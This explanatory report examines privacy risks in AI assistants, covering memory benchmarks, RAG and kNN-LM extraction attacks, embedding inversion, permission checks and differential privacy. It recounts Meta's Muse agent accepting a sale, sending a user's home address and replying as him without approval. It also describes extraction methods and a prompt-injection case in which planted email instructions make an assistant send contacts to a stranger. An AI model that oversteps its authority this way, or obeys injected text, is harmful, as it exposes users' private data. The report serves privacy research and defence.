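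Deleting a note prevents the program from inserting it again, but doesn't necessarily remove other copies. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes the controls for dots, OpenAI's "always on" agents, which can work with ChatGPT and workplace tools such as Slack. An agent is a language model system that carries out a series of actions, such as sending messages, without waiting for an instruction each time. Users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. They can separately ask OpenAI to delete or correct their personal information.

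Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to someone's credit card account could read the whole transaction history within seconds. The owner can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. Someone who wants an assistant to know only a delivery address would do better to type it in than to connect a mailbox that contains it.

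### Whether a disclosure fits its setting

When an assistant writes on Doris's behalf, someone else often reads the output. Doris is entitled to everything in her own notes, so a check on who is using the assistant will let her through. But her landlord, her doctor and the buyer of her old bicycle should each receive a different small part of those notes.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which someone originally shared the information. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who appropriately shares medical data with a physician but would not expect it to reach a bank's loan officer. A system that simply labels health data "private" would treat both recipients the same, so it would either withhold the data from the physician or release it to the loan officer.

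Suppose Doris asks her assistant to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. Her notes include her address, her phone number, her sister's illness and the amount in her savings account. The landlord needs her address to identify the home and her phone number to arrange a visit. Her sister's illness is irrelevant, though mentioning it might make the letter more persuasive. It is less clear whether the letter should say that Doris works from home. That would help the landlord choose a time, but it would also tell him when she is in.

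### Tests of what assistants disclose

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests this kind of choice. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which uses the benchmark, each invented user has roughly 100 or more attributes, covering areas such as health, finance, legal matters and relationships. The model receives the user's accumulated memories in its prompt and must complete a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing an email to a landlord. Each attribute is labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. Sharing the same attribute can be necessary in one task and a violation in another, so a model can't do well by always withholding some kinds of information.

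*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 69 percent of attributes among leading models. The worst result doesn't represent a typical assistant, and developers have replaced many of the models available in 2025. The profiles also contain an unusual number of sensitive details. But a much lower rate could still cause trouble when the notes are long. If 95 of Doris's notes don't belong in an email and the model wrongly includes each of them 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 62 percent of her emails will contain at least one.

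Counting only violations would reward an assistant that never used stored information. *Mitigating Over-Personalization* therefore also discusses whether a model uses that information when it would legitimately help. For example, an assistant should give the landlord the right phone number but leave it out of a product review.

How a program presents the notes may affect which ones the model uses. Much of the earlier work on the problem assumed that the notes are a flat list and that the model must work out which items are relevant. *Mitigating Over-Personalization* examines whether it helps to group them by subject or arrange them in a hierarchy. A program could go further and insert only the group that a task needs, so that Doris's medical notes never enter the prompt for a letter about a boiler. But the program must then decide what the task needs, and it can misjudge relevance just as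 the model can. If it leaves out the group that contains her phone number, even a very capable model can't supply the number.

*Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. So a firm that fine-tunes an assistant to sound friendlier, for example, should repeat its privacy tests afterwards, even if the new training text contains no personal data.

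Most of these tests look at a single message or action. *Loose Lips* places PrivacyLens and ConfAIde, two benchmarks from 2024, in this group along with CIMemories. It introduces a version of CIMemories in which agents converse, to study how leakage depends on the prompt, the model family and the number of turns. Conversations matter because the other side can ask follow-up questions. An assistant that leaves Doris's address out of its first message to a buyer might include it in the fourth, after the buyer has asked which part of town she lives in and whether there is parking.

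A message can also reveal something it doesn't state. *InferPriv* (2026) tests what an "honest-but-curious" recipient, who doesn't try to trick the assistant, can work out from its reply. For example, a reply that Doris is never free on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings because of "appointments" might suggest regular hospital treatment. *InferPriv* found that models leaked substantially more through such clues than through direct statements. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leakage, but recipients could still infer sensitive details.

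This risk is small for phone numbers and larger for addresses. A clue in an email may reveal a phone number's area code, but not the remaining digits. A remark that Doris lives ten minutes from the station might narrow the 50,000 homes in her town to 500, and adding that she lives "above the bakery" might leave only one. A filter that searches outgoing messages for her exact address would let both remarks through.

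### The address that Muse sent

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can act for a user across several apps. Later that month, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it manage his Facebook Marketplace listings, which included a used keyboard. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives Robb's account of what followed. Muse accepted a low offer for the keyboard and sent the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and didn't know about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

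Markus Brinsa writes on his blog Chatbots Behaving Badly that Robb himself entered the address as the pickup location, then chose "Allow Always" instead of "Allow One Time" when Muse asked for permission to run the listing. Robb thought this would let Muse answer messages without asking him each time, but expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. He has since said that the permission settings were partly to blame.

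Most sellers give their address to a buyer who is coming to collect something, so the recipient and the type of information were not unusual. The disclosure was inappropriate because Robb expected to approve a sale before Muse sent the address. He would presumably also have made sure that he was at home. A filter that blocked the address completely would have prevented the leak but also made collection impossible.

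When Robb asked for an explanation, Muse replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address. This is plausible, but a model generates such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it isn't reliable evidence of why Muse sent the message. Meta's logs would be better evidence. David Singleton of the Muse team said that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar earlier cases Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb disputes that this happened in his case, saying Muse didn't ask him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived.

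According to Brinsa, Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked friends to test it, and Muse sent the address again. The evidence for this second disclosure is weaker than for the first, for which Robb published a screenshot of Muse's own summary. The recipients were also friends rather than strangers. If the account is accurate, the second disclosure matters more than the first, because Robb had told the agent directly what he wanted and could no longer have misunderstood the settings.

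Nobody outside Meta knows why the instruction failed. Muse may have saved it in one conversation and not inserted it in the prompts for others, in which case a better memory feature would help. Or the instruction may have been in the prompt along with the pickup address, the earlier approval and a buyer asking where to come, and the model based its reply on those instead. In that case, the address would have to stay out of the prompt until Robb approved a sale.

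Meta could also have an ordinary program compare each outgoing message with the address on file and hold any match until Robb approved it. This check wouldn't depend on the model following an instruction, and it would interrupt him only when a message contained the address. But like a filter on training text, a simple comparison would miss an address written in an unexpected way, such as "number fourteen, Fennel St".

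## How datastores leak and how access to them is controlled

A datastore holds Doris Pettifer's exact phone number, so a stranger who extracts her record gets the right digits instead of a guess. Researchers have measured how often such extraction succeeds by attacking their own systems, first kNN-LMs and later RAG systems. The main defence is an ordinary program that checks who is asking before any record reaches the model.

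### Private emails in a kNN-LM

In their study of kNN-LMs, Huang and colleagues treated the Enron emails as a company's private data. They compared the public GPT-2 model with a version fine-tuned on the emails, and tested each with and without a datastore of the same emails. The emails contained 1,621 different phone numbers, 758 email addresses and 1,396 web addresses.

To extract identifiers, the researchers had each system continue phrases that often come before contact details, 10,000 times in all. An attacker can't look up which results are real, so the researchers ranked them by how much more likely each text was under the system than under a model never exposed to the emails. They then counted the real identifiers in the top 1,000. In a second attack, they tried to recover whole passages and counted those that closely matched a real email.

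| System | Perplexity on new emails | Phone numbers | Email addresses | Web addresses | All identifiers | Whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20.63 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with datastore | 18.41 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with datastore | 16.12 | 25 | 23 | 6 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore is a greater privacy risk than fine-tuning on the same data. The table only weakly supports this when a developer uses one or the other. The public model with a datastore leaked seven more identifiers than the fine-tuned model, but five of these were web addresses, and both leaked the same number of phone numbers. The datastore model also leaked fewer whole passages. The gap was much wider in a similar test on medical transcriptions, where the datastore model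 leaked 122 passages and the fine-tuned model leaked 769.

The evidence against using a datastore with a fine-tuned model is stronger. Adding the datastore increased the number of leaked phone numbers from 11 to 25, and more whole passages leaked in both collections.

The attack extracted only 1.5 percent of the phone numbers even from the system that leaked the most. The researchers didn't check whether an attacker could tell whose numbers they were, though they point out that public information might reveal the owners. Their attacker could also see the probabilities the system assigned to each text, which many chatbots don't show. The study didn't cover datastores that only their owner can query, so its results don't apply to them.

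Giving the datastore more weight in the mixture improved predictions but leaked more identifiers. Using more neighbours also improved predictions, and it reduced leakage because a few private records then had less influence on each token. This helps with ordinary text, but in a directory the extra neighbours can outweigh Doris's own entry.

### Removing the numbers

Huang and colleagues' first remedy was to sanitize the datastore by replacing every identifier in it. They tried an end-of-text token, a fixed dummy value, and a random public identifier of the same type as replacements. They also made a sanitized version of the model by fine-tuning on emails without the identifiers.

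Their second remedy was to use separate encoders for keys and queries. A kNN-LM normally uses the same model to turn stored text into keys and the current text into a query. The query encoder also makes the model's own next-token predictions, so anything it has memorized can appear in the output, while the key encoder only helps to find neighbours.

| Encoders used with a sanitized datastore | Identifiers extracted | Perplexity |
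|---|---|---|
| Both sanitized | 0 | 16.38 to 16.83 |
| Only the query encoder sanitized | 0 or 1 | 16.24 to 16.29 |
| Only the key encoder sanitized | 16 to 23 | 16.16 to 16.32 |

The ranges cover the three kinds of replacement. The last row shows that cleaning the datastore isn't enough if the model has already trained on the numbers. The low counts in the other rows include only identifiers that the software could recognise, as in the tests by Lukas and colleagues.

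Separate encoders were less useful when Huang and colleagues replaced the private datastore with Wikipedia text. Using a fine-tuned key encoder and a public query encoder reduced the number of passages an attacker could recover from 656 to 54. But perplexity rose to 31.57, worse than the 30.28 of the public model alone, which leaked nothing.

Removing phone numbers from a datastore hardly changes perplexity, because they make up very little of the text in emails, but a colleague who asks the assistant for Doris's number can no longer get it. Replacing the numbers with random public ones gave the best perplexity of the three methods when both encoders were sanitized, but it would be the worst choice for that colleague, because the assistant might give her a stranger's working number. Sanitizing therefore suits a collection of old emails that helps an assistant answer questions about company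 procedures, but not a directory, which consists almost entirely of the strings that sanitizing would remove.

### Extraction from RAG systems

A RAG system puts the records it retrieves in the prompt, and models copy well from prompts. An attacker needs the search to return records he hasn't seen yet, and the model to repeat them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on four collections, including the Enron emails. Depending on the attack, 12 to 61 percent of the retrieved records were new to the attacker. When each attack also avoided queries similar to its earlier ones, the best result rose to 72 percent. These figures count records that reached the prompt, and the model may not have repeated all of them.

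In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave each attack 200 queries and counted the different records that appeared in the answers, as a share of the most that 200 searches could have returned. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed RPDR.) On the Enron emails, the best attack reached 88.3 percent of this maximum with Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2 percent with GPT-5.1. If each search returned five directory entries, 200 searches could return at most 1,000 of the 10,000 people, and 88 percent of that would be about 880.

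Success varied greatly between models. The attack that worked best on Gemini 3 Flash reached only 6.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3, but another attack reached 64.4 percent. A developer who tests a system against only one attack could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

Total leakage was roughly the share of the maximum that the searches covered multiplied by the share of queries that made the model repeat a record. For the best attack on GPT-5.1, these rates were 85.7 and 99.0 percent, which multiply to 84.8 percent, close to the measured leakage of 83.2 percent. A defence can therefore reduce leakage by lowering either rate.

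Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, with a correlation of about 0.58. Systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved records also leaked more. Both qualities also make an assistant useful to Doris's colleague, who wants it to follow her instructions and copy the record exactly. Developers have released newer models since these tests and may have trained some of them to resist such attacks, so the rates are not a guide to current products.

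Some defences worked well against known attacks. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a second model that screened incoming questions cut all six attacks to 2 percent or less. But when the researchers disguised the requests, they still extracted up to 59.6 percent of the maximum. Adding a check on the answers lowered the highest figure to 30 percent.

Another defence rejects records that aren't similar enough to the question. In tests by Qi and colleagues, one such threshold cut the share of new records from 12–61 percent to 6–31 percent. Stricter thresholds stopped nearly all the attacks but also rejected records that legitimate users needed. Such thresholds would do little to protect a directory, because a stranger's question about Doris Pettifer matches her entry as closely as a colleague's does.

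The format of the records also affects how much leaks. Qi and colleagues found that attackers got more private information per token from a datastore of separate facts, each linking two things by a relation, than from one of whole emails. Directories already hold compact facts like these, as do the databases of facts that Zhao and colleagues extracted from training text.

Someone may be able to copy a whole directory without attacking the system. If everyone who can open the assistant may ask for any number, one person can ask for all 10,000 one at a time, and each request is legitimate. A limit of 20 numbers per person per day would make this take 500 days and would rarely inconvenience anyone else.

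Sometimes an attacker only wants to know whether a person is in the datastore. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, includes this among the risks. It hardly matters for a staff directory, but Doris's presence on a clinic's patient list is itself private medical information.

### Memorized data in a RAG system

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether adding a datastore makes a model less likely to disclose what it has memorized. In ten-turn conversations, they tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from three models that had trained on the Enron emails. They gave the models a datastore of Wikipedia articles that contained none of these contact details.

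Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74 to 83 percent when the system cleared the conversation before each turn, but by only 26 to 38 percent when it kept the whole conversation. Keeping only one earlier turn raised disclosure to about the same level as keeping the full history. A company that tests its assistant with single questions may greatly underestimate how much the assistant leaks in conversation.

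The retrieved articles mostly helped by adding text. Random passages of the same length produced at least 91 percent of the reduction when the system cleared the history, and 47 to 78 percent when it kept the history. A plausible explanation is that extra text makes a prompt look less like the emails the model memorized. The reduction is a side effect, and developers shouldn't rely on it as a defence.

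Khaderi and colleagues counted an identifier only if it did not appear in anything the model had just read. Without this rule, they would have counted many addresses that the attacker had typed in. Such copies made up 29 to 53 percent of the matches in their main experiment.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A RAG system usually stores an embedding of each record, and someone who obtains the embeddings may be able to recover the text. The attacker also needs access to the model that produced them. The attacker can then embed many texts and train a language model to reconstruct each text from its embedding, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains.

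These attacks have improved quickly. According to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), researchers in 2020 could recover some keywords or an unordered set of words, and by 2023 Morris and colleagues could reconstruct text from commercial embeddings with high accuracy. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested a version of the 2023 method on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, they recovered 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

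The one-quarter recovery rate may not apply to Doris's directory entry, even though the entry has only 44 characters. Most words in an instruction can be partly predicted from the others, but the digits of her phone number can't, and embeddings capture digits poorly. An attacker might recover her name and learn that the entry contains a phone number, but get some digits wrong. Elaasar and Lopes did not test random numbers, and they caution that their results apply to one version of the attack.

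Many RAG systems store the text next to its embedding because the program has to put the text in the prompt, so a thief who copies the whole database can read the text without reconstructing it from the embedding. Inversion matters more when a firm keeps the text but stores the embeddings with another company, or deletes Doris's entry but forgets its embedding. Adding random noise to embeddings can make inversion harder, but it also distorts the meaning that the search depends on. *Shadow Queries* describes another defence, which multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This fails because an attacker can rescale the embeddings to a standard length. The safest course is to protect embeddings as carefully as the records.

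### Checking permissions before the search

The tests of RAG extraction allowed the attacker to search the whole datastore. A firm can avoid this by restricting each search to the records that the person asking is allowed to see:

1. Authenticate the user. The program establishes who is asking from a login and ignores any identity the user claims in the conversation. Doris can then ask for her own details without the assistant having to believe anyone who types her name.
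2. Filter by rights. The program looks up which records and fields this person may see. A colleague may see everyone's phone number but not their home addresses, a manager may also see the addresses of her own staff, and a customer may see only his own entry.
3. Search. The program looks for matches among the permitted records and ignores the rest.
4. Insert the result. Only the permitted fields of the matching record go into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.
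5. Log the request. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for managing AI in companies, recommends recording the query, the user, the decision, the reason for it, and the identity and version of each source.

The system has to check a customer's permissions before it adds records from the datastore to the prompt, because a model can disclose anything in its prompt. If the prompt doesn't contain someone's phone number, the model can't copy it from there, however the customer words the question. The model could still disclose the number if it memorized it in training.

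Language models are poorly suited to controlling access to data. *ARBITER* (2025) used one to decide which documents people in different roles could see, and it was 85 percent accurate on artificial test data. At that rate, it would make about 150 wrong decisions in 1,000 requests, disclosing some data without authorization and withholding some from people entitled to it. An ordinary program that compares a user's role with a list of permissions always makes the same decision for the same role and permissions.

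Filtering by permission before the search also helps the program find records the user is allowed to see. If the program searches everything first and keeps the five best matches, all five may be records the user isn't allowed to see. Removing them leaves nothing, even if the sixth-best match was permitted and contained the answer. If the system then said it had hidden five results, the user would also learn that such records exist.

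Even so, checking the permissions again just before the text goes into the prompt is worthwhile, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends. The search index may contain an old copy of them. Some systems also follow links between records, for example from Doris's to her manager's, and have to check the permissions for each linked record as well. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one design that does this at every step.

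Redacting the model's answer is a useful second safeguard, but it has the usual gaps of a text filter. *Permit* (2026) argues more broadly that filtering documents and fields doesn't control how a model uses the information it receives.

### Where permission checks fail

A filter applies whatever permissions it finds, even if they are wrong. Suppose someone in the personnel department saved a spreadsheet of home addresses in a folder that all staff can open, and for years nobody noticed it. Once the firm connects the folder to an assistant, any employee who asks about Doris can get her address in seconds. The assistant has made an old mistake much easier to exploit. A firm should therefore review its permissions before it connects a folder, and remove any data that the assistant doesn't need.

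Records that a user is permitted to see can also reveal more when combined. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that models can infer sensitive information from harmless-looking fragments in several documents. For example, one file might mention that the only employee on Fennel Street is on sick leave, and another might list a parcel for Doris on the same street, which together suggest that Doris is the employee on leave.

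Caches can also leak personal data. To save time and money, a program may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks the same question. If a manager asks for Doris's address and the program stores the answer under the question alone, the next person to ask will get it without any permission check. The program should store answers separately for each set of permissions, or keep personal data out of the cache. Faults in shared software can also expose one user's data to another. *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (Edemacu and Wu, 2024) mentions a case in which ChatGPT leaked users' chat history because of a flaw in software for Redis, a program often used as a cache.

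A retrieved document can also contain hidden instructions that an attacker wrote to change what the model does, which is a form of prompt injection. Suppose Doris's assistant can read her mailbox and send replies. A stranger emails her a message containing such instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering one of her questions. The permission check allows this because Doris has the right to read the message. If the model follows the instructions, the assistant may send her contacts to the stranger.

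In this case, the stranger reached the model without logging in, which breaks Huang and colleagues' assumption that outsiders can't attack a datastore used only by its owner. When the assistant can also send messages, checking Doris's access rights is not enough. A separate program should also check whether the recipient may have the data, or ask Doris to approve the message. The system can also keep her contacts out of the prompt while it processes mail from strangers.

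An attacker who can add documents can also plant a false number, as scammers have done on the web. So limiting who can change the directory is as important as limiting who can read it.

### Keeping the records on the user's device

Permission checks don't stop the company that runs the model from receiving the records in the prompt. With client-side retrieval, the records stay on the user's phone or computer, and the search runs there. A small model on the device can write the whole answer, but usually not as well as a large model on a company's servers.

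Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describes a way to combine the two, called P³:

1. The large model on the server receives the question without any personal records and drafts the next few tokens of the answer.
2. The small model on the device searches the user's records and checks each drafted token against them. If a token is much less likely than the best alternative, the small model replaces it and discards the rest of the draft.
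3. If the replacement contains a personal identifier, the device sends a placeholder to the server instead.
4. The server continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

In tests on personalised questions, P³ achieved 90.3 to 95.7 percent of the quality of a system that sent the user's whole profile to the server. The small model wrote only about 9 percent of the tokens. When Salemi tried to infer personal details from what the server received, leakage was 1.5 to 3.5 percent higher than from the question alone. The placeholders protect only the identifiers the device recognises, and the other corrections can still reveal something about the user.

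A phone number suits this arrangement well because the large model doesn't need the digits to write the rest of the answer. If Doris's sister asks her assistant to write a message giving a plumber Doris's number, the server can write "You can reach Doris on" followed by a placeholder, and the sister's phone can fill in the digits. The company that runs the server learns that the sister asked about Doris, but it doesn't receive the number.

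Client-side retrieval works best for a person's own contacts. To use it for the firm's directory, the firm would have to copy 10,000 entries to every employee's device, and a single lost phone might expose them all. Client-side retrieval also doesn't determine who should receive the finished message, so an assistant can still send a correct number to someone who shouldn't have it.

In principle, the server could instead work on encrypted records without decrypting them. Salemi notes that this can be more than 1,000 times slower and that no major provider offers it.

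### Differential privacy

Permission checks control which records reach the model. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's record can affect the output, whoever receives it. The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A randomized system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

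Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In this example, D is the directory with Doris's entry, D′ is the directory without it, and S is the set of answers that contain her number. Under the formula, the chance of such an answer with her entry included is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε and δ are both 0, her entry can have no effect on the answers.

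Developers can apply this definition to training with a method called DP-SGD. For each batch of training examples, DP-SGD calculates the adjustment that each example would make to the model's weights and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the adjustments, adds random noise and updates the weights. One email can therefore change the weights only a little, and the noise hides most of that change.

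Huang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to a kNN-LM that kept its private datastore. At ε = 5, the attack recovered only seven identifiers, but perplexity rose from 16.12 to 29.17, almost as high as for the public model alone. At ε = 10, the attack recovered 44 identifiers, compared with 54 without DP-SGD, and perplexity was 17.55. They note that the whole system is not differentially private at either setting, because the guarantee covers only training, and the model still reads the unprotected datastore on every query.

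To protect retrieval as well, the system has to limit what each record contributes to an answer. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by voting. The program retrieves, say, 50 records and divides them at random into ten groups of five. It runs the model separately on each group, and each run supplies one vote for the next token. The program adds noise to the vote counts and outputs the token with the highest noisy count. Since each record is in only one group, it can change only one vote.

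Every token chosen this way uses some of the privacy budget, which is the total ε the developer allows. In an example from Koga and colleagues, the system was asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. It wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of budget before it reached "novel". Their improved version uses budget only for tokens on which the voters disagree with a model that has seen no records. At a budget of about 10, it answered questions better than a model without retrieval.

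Doris's number would still lose the vote. Only one of the ten groups can contain her entry, so only one run has the right digits, and it would have to win ten votes in a row against the other nine. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a different method with the same effect. The method collects several draft answers and passes on only their most frequent keywords, which are unlikely to include a number that appears in one record.

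### Why a hidden record cannot be supplied

The definition leads to the same result whatever method a developer uses. Suppose Doris's number appears in only one record and the assistant answers with one ten-digit number. Without her record, it can only guess, with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being right. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so including her record can raise that chance to at most about 3 × 10⁻⁷, plus δ. If δ is negligible, this is at most one correct answer in about 3.4 million.

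| ε | Largest possible increase | Highest chance of giving a ten-digit number | Highest chance of giving one of 50,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 1 in 3.4 million | 6% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 1 in 1,100 | no useful limit |
| 24 | 26 billion times | no useful limit | no useful limit |

The table leaves out δ, which can matter more than ε. Huang and colleagues set δ to 1 divided by the number of training examples. For a directory of 10,000 entries, δ would be 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times the limit that ε = 8 gives for a phone number. A developer would need a much smaller δ to protect the numbers properly.

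The limit applies to every recipient, so a system that hides Doris's record from the stranger also hides it from her colleague, who is entitled to the number. For an assistant to give the colleague the right number 90 percent of the time, ε would have to be about 23 or δ close to 0.9, and either would leave the number practically unprotected.

Small values of ε are also hard to maintain. Differential privacy accounts for repeated questions by adding up their budgets, so three answers at ε = 8 each have a combined ε of 24. At that level the guarantee no longer protects Doris's number, although the system may not disclose it. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of these methods, warns that a budget for one answer says little about a long series of them. *Private-RAG* (2025), an early attempt to solve this problem, describes its method as the first differentially private framework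 for RAG that supports multiple queries. *ScoreShield* (2026) describes a method that answers 100 questions within a total ε of 10 by excluding each record once that record's budget runs out. This works for questions that many records can help answer, but not for a request for Doris's number, which only one record contains.

The protection a given ε provides also depends on whether the guarantee covers a single email or all of a person's records. If Doris's number appears in 300 emails and the guarantee covers one email at a time, the bound for all 300 together is 300 times the stated ε. A number that appears in many people's records, such as the company credit card number in Brown and colleagues' example, may leak even when the guarantee covers all of each person's records, because removing any one person's data would make little difference to how often the number appears.

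Differential privacy is therefore better suited to questions about groups. A firm could use it to tell a bus company roughly how many employees live in each part of town, because one address hardly changes the answer. The firm could handle requests for individual phone numbers with an ordinary lookup and a permission check, which can give Doris's number to her colleague but not to a stranger.

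## Weights, prompt and datastore compared

Few researchers have put the same personal data in a model's weights and in a datastore to see which works better. The closest experiments used people's emails, scientific articles and invented biographies instead of phone numbers, and only the one with invented biographies required exact answers.

### Adapting a model to one person

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tests both methods as ways to tailor a model's answers to a particular user. It uses LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks, such as writing an email subject line in the user's style. Each user has a profile of earlier documents, averaging 16 to 205 per user depending on the task. The model is FlanT5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters.

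For retrieval, a program picked four documents from the user's profile and put them in the prompt. For fine-tuning, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. They trained a separate adapter for each user, with 50 passes over that user's profile. Neither method let one user's data influence another user's answers.

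Compared with the model alone, retrieval improved scores by 14.92 percent on average and fine-tuning by 1.07 percent. Using both improved them by 15.98 percent.

| Task | Model alone | User's own adapter | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two papers the user cited (accuracy) | 50.2% | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Tag a film as the user would (accuracy) | 35.9% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| Write an email subject line (word overlap) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.433 |
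| Write the title of a paper (word overlap) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.480 |

The adapter column gives the best of four adapter sizes, and the retrieval column is for a system that chose a search method for each question. Word overlap compares the model's text with what the user wrote, and 1 is a perfect match.

The citation task put fine-tuning at a disadvantage because the profiles contained no examples of it. The researchers instead trained each adapter to write abstracts from titles, which is poor preparation for choosing a citation. But the film-tagging adapters were trained on the tagging task itself and still gained almost nothing. Retrieval didn't always help either, and when it used simple word matching, the model rewrote tweets slightly worse than with no profile at all.

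Fine-tuning was more likely to help users with long profiles, while retrieval was less likely to help them, probably because the search had more documents to choose from. Fine-tuning brought its largest gains on email subject lines. Salemi and Zamani suggest this is because the emails came from a private collection that the model had not seen.

These tasks test style and preferences. A subject line with most of the right words gets most of the credit, but Doris Pettifer's phone number is useless if one digit is wrong. An adapter that has learned little about how someone writes might still recite a phone number after 50 passes over it. The study doesn't test this, and its results are better evidence about cost.

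The smallest adapters are 55 megabytes each, so giving one to each of the 10,000 people in the directory would take 550 gigabytes, while all their phone numbers fit in 42 kilobytes. If every employee is allowed to see every number, each adapter has to be trained on the whole directory, and changing Doris's number means retraining all 10,000. Separate adapters make more sense for data that belongs to one user.

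### Keeping to the access rules

Most data in a firm is shared by some people and hidden from others. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, asked how a language model could respect such rules. Their standard is non-interference, which means that records a user may not see have no effect at all on the answers that user gets:

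if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

Here U is the set of people using the system, x is their question and f is the system. D and D′ are two versions of the firm's data, D_U is the part of D that everyone in U may see, and S is any set of possible answers. Suppose two versions of the directory differ only in Doris's home address, which her colleague may not see. Under non-interference, each possible answer to the colleague's question must have the same probability with both versions.

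A single model fine-tuned on all the firm's data breaks this rule, because every record can affect every answer. Differential privacy limits the effect but removes it only when ε and δ are both zero, and then the model learns nothing from the private data. The firm can satisfy the rule by training a separate model for each set of users, using only the records that everyone in the set may see, or by keeping one public model and retrieving only records the user may see.

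Training a separate model for each group of users soon becomes impractical, because ten people can form 1,023 different groups, and any group might use the assistant together, for example to write a shared document. A directory usually needs fewer models because many employees have the same rights. With four levels of access, the firm would need four models, but it would have to retrain at least one whenever somebody's data or rights changed.

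Wutschitz and colleagues also assume an attacker who can inspect the model's weights. Retrieval still protects private data from this attacker because the weights are trained only on public data, whereas a fine-tuned model must be withheld from anyone who isn't allowed to see all of its training data.

To measure usefulness, the study treated scientific authors as users and their articles as private documents. GPT-3 was given the first part of an abstract and had to predict the rest. The table gives its perplexity on 50 abstracts from each collection when it was given the first 10 percent. Lower perplexity is better.

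| System | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Model fine-tuned on everyone's articles | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Model fine-tuned on articles the authors may see | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Public model with retrieval from the same articles | 8.42 | 8.45 |

Retrieval matched the personalized models on journal articles and clearly beat them on preprints. With only 50 abstracts, the small difference on journal articles means little. Fine-tuning on everyone's articles barely helped with one collection and made predictions worse for the other.

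The personalized models and retrieval both had access to the main text of the article whose abstract they were predicting, so GPT-3 could reuse its phrases. In a larger test on journal articles, retrieval from the authors' other articles alone reduced perplexity from 10.9 to 9.71, while retrieval from a random author's documents raised it to 11.2. The researchers didn't test personalized models without the current article. The tests that included the article are more relevant to a directory, because a directory contains the answer. But perplexity averages over many words, so it doesn't show how often either system would give a whole phone number correctly.

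With retrieval, the firm can also see which records the model had in its prompt. If the assistant gives a colleague a wrong number for Doris, the firm can open the record and correct it. With a fine-tuned model, the firm can trace the answer only to the whole training collection.

### Teaching facts or teaching lookups

Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned existing models either to memorize facts about invented people, including birth dates and addresses, or to request them from a database. Only exact answers counted as correct. They used between 500 and 50,000 facts and trained each model until it answered at least 95 percent correctly. Because both methods had to reach that level, the experiment compares the side effects of learning the facts more than how accurate each method can be.

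Memorizing facts made the models worse at choosing sensible sentence endings, while learning to look facts up hardly affected this ability. Memorizing harmed larger models less, but their scores also fell once they had to learn more than about 10,000 facts.

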